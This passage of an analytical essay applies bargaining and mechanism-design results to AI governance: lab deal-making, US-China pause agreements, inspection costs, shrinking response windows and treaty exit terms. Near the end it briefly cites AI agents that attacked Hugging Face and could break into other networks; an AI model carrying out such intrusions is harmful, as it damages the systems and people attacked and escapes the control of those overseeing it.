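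The labs also have to keep using the matchmaker after it has introduced them. In the first case, each pays half the fee, or 0.2, and keeps 0.1. If they deal directly next time, each saves 0.2 but may lose access to later deals. With one possible deal per period, the threat of exclusion deters them only if their discount factor is above two-thirds. Kapelko thinks a small group of labs would easily meet such a condition, but it becomes harder to meet if they expect the race to end after a few more deals.

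Even a full fund could do harm, because some alignment research also makes models more capable, so part of the money would speed up the race. Kapelko proves that if that share exceeds a critical level, no increase in the number of deals lets safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the model, a very large number of deals is counterproductive if any of the money advances capabilities. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure how much each project contributes to capabilities before paying for it, and Kapelko admits that there is no accepted way to do this for some important kinds of research.

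The proposal also assumes that labs can rarely arrange such deals themselves, although OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise in 2025 without a matchmaker. Its legal position is stronger than a pacing agreement's because the 1984 act was meant to protect joint research ventures. But the act protects such ventures with or without a safety fee. American law therefore makes it easier for labs to pool their research, which speeds up the race in Kapelko's model, than to agree to slow down.

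## Applying the tests to governments: the United States and China

Antitrust law doesn't stop a government from ordering its labs to slow down, but other governments may not do the same. If the United States restrained its developers while China's continued, American labs would lose ground, and the danger might fall by less than hoped.

The overall risk could even rise if only the leading country slows down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, using the same kind of illustrative inputs as the earlier model of three labs. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader alone adopts a ceiling on monthly risk, its own AI becomes less dangerous, but the overall chance rises to 97 percent. This is because the ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable, which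 gives the follower time to catch up despite having done less safety research.

### What changes without a court

Unlike labs with a lawful contract, states can't sue each other to enforce an agreement. Fey and Ramsay point out in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that this makes voluntary participation a stricter requirement. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, a party has to expect a gain before it knows the final terms, and the contract then binds it. A state can still walk away after learning something about its opponent during the talks.

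Payment is also more awkward, because governments rarely buy each other's restraint with cash. They are more likely to offer lower tariffs, access to chips, or concessions in an unrelated dispute. Offering chips is risky, because a government also needs them to break the agreement. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Lower tariffs wouldn't directly shorten that time.

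The default right is also less clear. Each government can let its labs train, but each may also be able to stop the other's labs by cutting off chips or attacking data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state might do this if it thought a rival was about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. An attack would have to come before the system was finished, and the attacker might hope to keep the war limited. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, but if it is possible at all, the disagreement outcome includes some chance of war as well as a race.

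### When no agreement can rule out a fight

Fey and Ramsay find that whether any bargaining procedure can always produce a settlement that avoids war between two states depends on what the states are hiding from each other.

Suppose that both know the first state would win a war 60 percent of the time, but neither knows how much the other minds fighting. They can divide whatever they are fighting over 60 to 40. Each then gets what it would have won on average without paying for a war, so it accepts whatever its costs are. (Fey and Ramsay's example of this kind of uncertainty is Britain's ignorance of how far Hitler would go in the 1930s, so it isn't always harmless in practice.)

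Hidden strength is worse. Suppose that the prize is worth 1 and that each state is equally likely to be weak or strong, which only it knows. Equally matched states each win half the time, and a strong state beats a weak one 80 percent of the time. War costs each side 0.1. A strong state doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces, so it expects to win

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65 percent

of the time, and war is worth 0.55 to it.

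Suppose a procedure always kept the peace. A settlement is worth as much to a weak state as to a strong one, so a weak state could bargain exactly as a strong one would and get the same result. Both kinds must therefore receive the same amount on average. A strong state won't accept less than 0.55 on average, so each side must average at least 0.55, whichever kind it is. The two amounts would total at least 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no procedure can always keep the peace, even with a mediator.

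Fey and Ramsay (2008), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, prove the general result. War is unavoidable in some cases if

c₁ + c₂ < P₁ − P₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war, P₁ is the chance of victory that the first state expects when it is as strong as it could be, and P₂ is the first state's chance of victory as the second state sees it when the second is as strong as *it* could be. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. This is the same as adding up what the strongest type on each side expects from war and checking whether the total exceeds the prize. If it doesn't, a fixed division keeps the peace.

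An outsider could close the gap by adding 0.1 to the prize. In some cases, though, the subsidy would have to be as large as the prize, and few outsiders could offer the United States and China that much. Fey and Ramsay also prove that letting a mediator confiscate part of the prize doesn't help, because that leaves less to satisfy both sides.

The same test applies to a race if "war" is replaced by what each government expects to get without a deal. The hidden strength would then be how capable its unreleased models are. Suppose racing does no other harm but carries a 25 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. A strong state then expects 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. Two strong states together expect 0.98, which is less than the 1 available to divide, so an even division works. But if one government doesn't believe in the danger, it expects 0.65 from racing, and the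 total rises to 1.14. Agreeing on the size of the danger can therefore help the negotiators as much as a concession would.

Like Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, this one shows only that the risk of failure isn't zero. Two strong states that could prove their strength would each expect 0.4 from war and could easily settle. Inspections are the obvious way to provide that proof, but they create another problem.

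### What inspectors would see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side, and inspectors must visit 40 percent of each side's sites to deter cheating. If each 10 percent visited exposes secrets worth 3, each side loses 12 from the inspections and neither will sign. If each 10 percent exposes secrets worth 1, each side loses 4 and still gains 6 overall. So the layout of the sites alone can determine whether the two sides sign.

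Katzke and Futerman use this argument to distinguish superintelligence from AI in general. They draw on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would be using the system yet. Governments could limit what inspectors learn by keeping the computers that train such models away from the ones that run military AI.

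That is sensible, but it helps with only part of the problem. Separate buildings would let inspectors count chips without getting access to a military command system, but they would not hide a lab's research methods, which a rival could copy. The line between superintelligence and other AI also looks less clear in practice than it did in 2024, because the companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell to the armed forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions Pentagon awards of up to $200 million involving Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

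Satellites are also better at finding new data centres than at showing what existing ones are doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms let them train at smaller ones.

They reply that inspection needn't be very good. In their view the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A state that puts probability q on the other's restraint should hold back if

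10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think the winner would risk war, loss of control over its own AI, and the collapse of democracy at home. If winning alone were worth 9, q would have to be above 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, each side would cheat even if it were certain the other was complying. A government that trusts its own engineers may well think winning alone is worth more than 10, and Gan models both governments as believing this.

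### How an agreement can run out of time

Gan considers a pause in which both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. In Gan's model, a 24-month pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish can then protect the world from the other's AI. If it can't, the pause only lowers the chance from 99 to 79 percent.

The threat to such a pause is a secret programme. How long the leader has to respond depends on how fast the follower can catch up. Catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests, because the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

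Suppose the gap is 10 points, copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 0.25 points a month. If both countries have been advancing at the same speed, 1.25 points a month, the follower is 8 months behind. But once the leader stops, the follower needs

ln(1 + 0.1 × 10 / 0.25) / 0.1 ≈ 16 months

to catch up. In Gan's main example, where computing power also grows, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months. (American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a figure cited by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.)

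The 12 months are the response window, the time in which the leader can discover the secret programme and restart its own. Gan assumes that each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret without an answer. A country that is caught in time is back in the race and gets 1.0. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of escaping notice for a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

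2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), or mw ≥ 0.383.

So a shorter window requires more monitoring. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The window shrinks during the pause because computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, even though neither country's models have improved.

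| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain over racing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After 18.9 months, the window for reacting falls below 6.89 months. From then, inspections strict enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and the two countries would stop paying for them. In Powell's model of war, a state could see its rival growing stronger, but here the visible gap stays the same while the time to react shrinks.

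Several changes move the date:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
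| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Halving the cost of monitoring is enough for nearly all of the planned 36-month pause, because after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could overtake it. But Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it could expose, which worry Coe and Vaynman. By Gan's figures, the pause can't begin if the total cost is more than about 74 percent above the baseline, so there would be no agreement if inspections exposed secrets worth as much as the inspections themselves cost.

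### How much weight the date can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and the 18.9-month figure changes a lot when they do, so it isn't a forecast. The governments in the main example also think a race is less dangerous than the rest of Gan's model implies. If they used the model's own estimate of the danger, 80 percent, the leader would be too afraid of a race to restart it, and the follower could cheat without fear of retaliation. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat believable, but the pause could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower estimate of 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little to the two countries that it lasts only a few days.

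Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss, even if temporary. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by cheating. In the model, even a follower that cheats from the first day loses the race after the leader restarts on schedule, because once the follower is in front, it has nobody left to copy. A government would be tempted to cheat in this way only if it believed a temporary lead was useful, perhaps for an attack.

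However, the agreement may be less safe than "deterred" suggests. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that removes the temptation to cheat would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to deter cheating if both governments calculate as Gan assumes. For a 90 percent chance, a government would need monitoring that cost it about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

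The direction of the result is more dependable than the date, since more chips make a sprint faster under almost any assumptions. Gan takes the growth in computing power as given, but if the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would no longer shrink. That would be a much larger concession than a pause in training, because the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

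### How long it should last and how to leave

Finke asks what should end an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model. A survey of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment offers little guidance, because none of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a single member may leave.

Ideally, the agreement would end exactly when AI had become safe enough to develop, but that would be hard to verify. Governments could let a council of experts decide, but they might disagree with the council about which risks matter and resent the loss of control. An expiry date is easy to verify, but labs would spend the last months preparing to race. The agreement could also unravel early because everyone would know when it was due to end.

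Finke recommends that the limit apply for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would then replace the end date. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is fairly short compared with other treaties. The notice period is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement starts building a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the members might still be bound when the outsider was ready to train.

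This fits reasonably well with Gan's numbers. A country that gives notice is less dangerous than one that cheats, because its rival can start preparing at once, and in the main example, after two years the response window is still longer than four months. But the fixed period should probably be short. With Gan's payoffs, both countries would still want to continue at a 12-month review, but a review after 24 months would come too late. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, from 2035 to 2040, would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips.

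Patell and Guest consider a policy in which the United States would keep developing powerful AI without slowing down, but would promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. Those countries would then have less reason to attack first. The problem is the one Acemoglu found with rulers. If an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominance and lose 5 by breaking the promise, it will make the promise, wait until it is dominant, and break it. Even a sincere government may be followed by one with different aims.

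Patell and Guest accept that such a promise is hard to believe if everyone is certain that the United States will become dominant, but easier to believe if rivals doubt that it will. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the country to achieve it, and a 40 percent chance that it would then destroy the rival's independence. Together these give a 10 percent risk that the rival loses its independence this way. If the rival would attack first only at a risk above 8 percent, the United States can remove the reason to attack by bringing the 40 percent down to 32, without having to prove that it is harmless.

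Rivals also need to trust the promise only until they catch up or find another source of strength. Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Stronger guarantees would make an attack on a rival's independence difficult or impossible, but some depend on technology that nobody has yet. None of these measures would reduce the danger of an accident, so restraint could accompany a pause but not replace it.

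### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less than any of this. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. In a November speech, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made no commitment to slow down. The two sides also reached an understanding in Shenzhen about human control of military decisions, but the written statements don't include it.

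The incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American operation, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. A channel might also shorten the time governments need to decide on a response, which matters a good deal in Gan's model. But it isn't a form of monitoring, because a government would not report its own secret programme.

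The understanding on military decisions would be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have to examine the systems through which each country commands its forces, where Coe and Vaynman's problem is most severe. That may be one reason to leave the understanding unwritten, though a government also loses less by breaking an unwritten promise.

Both governments have given reasons that count against a slowdown. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats American technological dominance as a matter of national security. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes using exclusive groups or control of technology to hold others back.

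The American reason is a strong argument against slowing down alone but a weaker one against a verified pause by both countries, which would leave the United States in front. China has more reason to object to such a pause, because it would freeze China in second place. Gan's model gives an idea of how much this could matter. In the main example, the two countries would have equal control over the outcome, and a pause can hold until month 18.9. If the leader would have 60 percent of the control, the follower gains less from a pause, and it can hold only until month 2.9.

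China would therefore probably want something in return for stopping, and the September talks covered trade as well as AI. Lower tariffs would be safer for the United States to offer than advanced chips, but a tariff cut is easy to reverse, so China would have to trust the next administration to keep them low.
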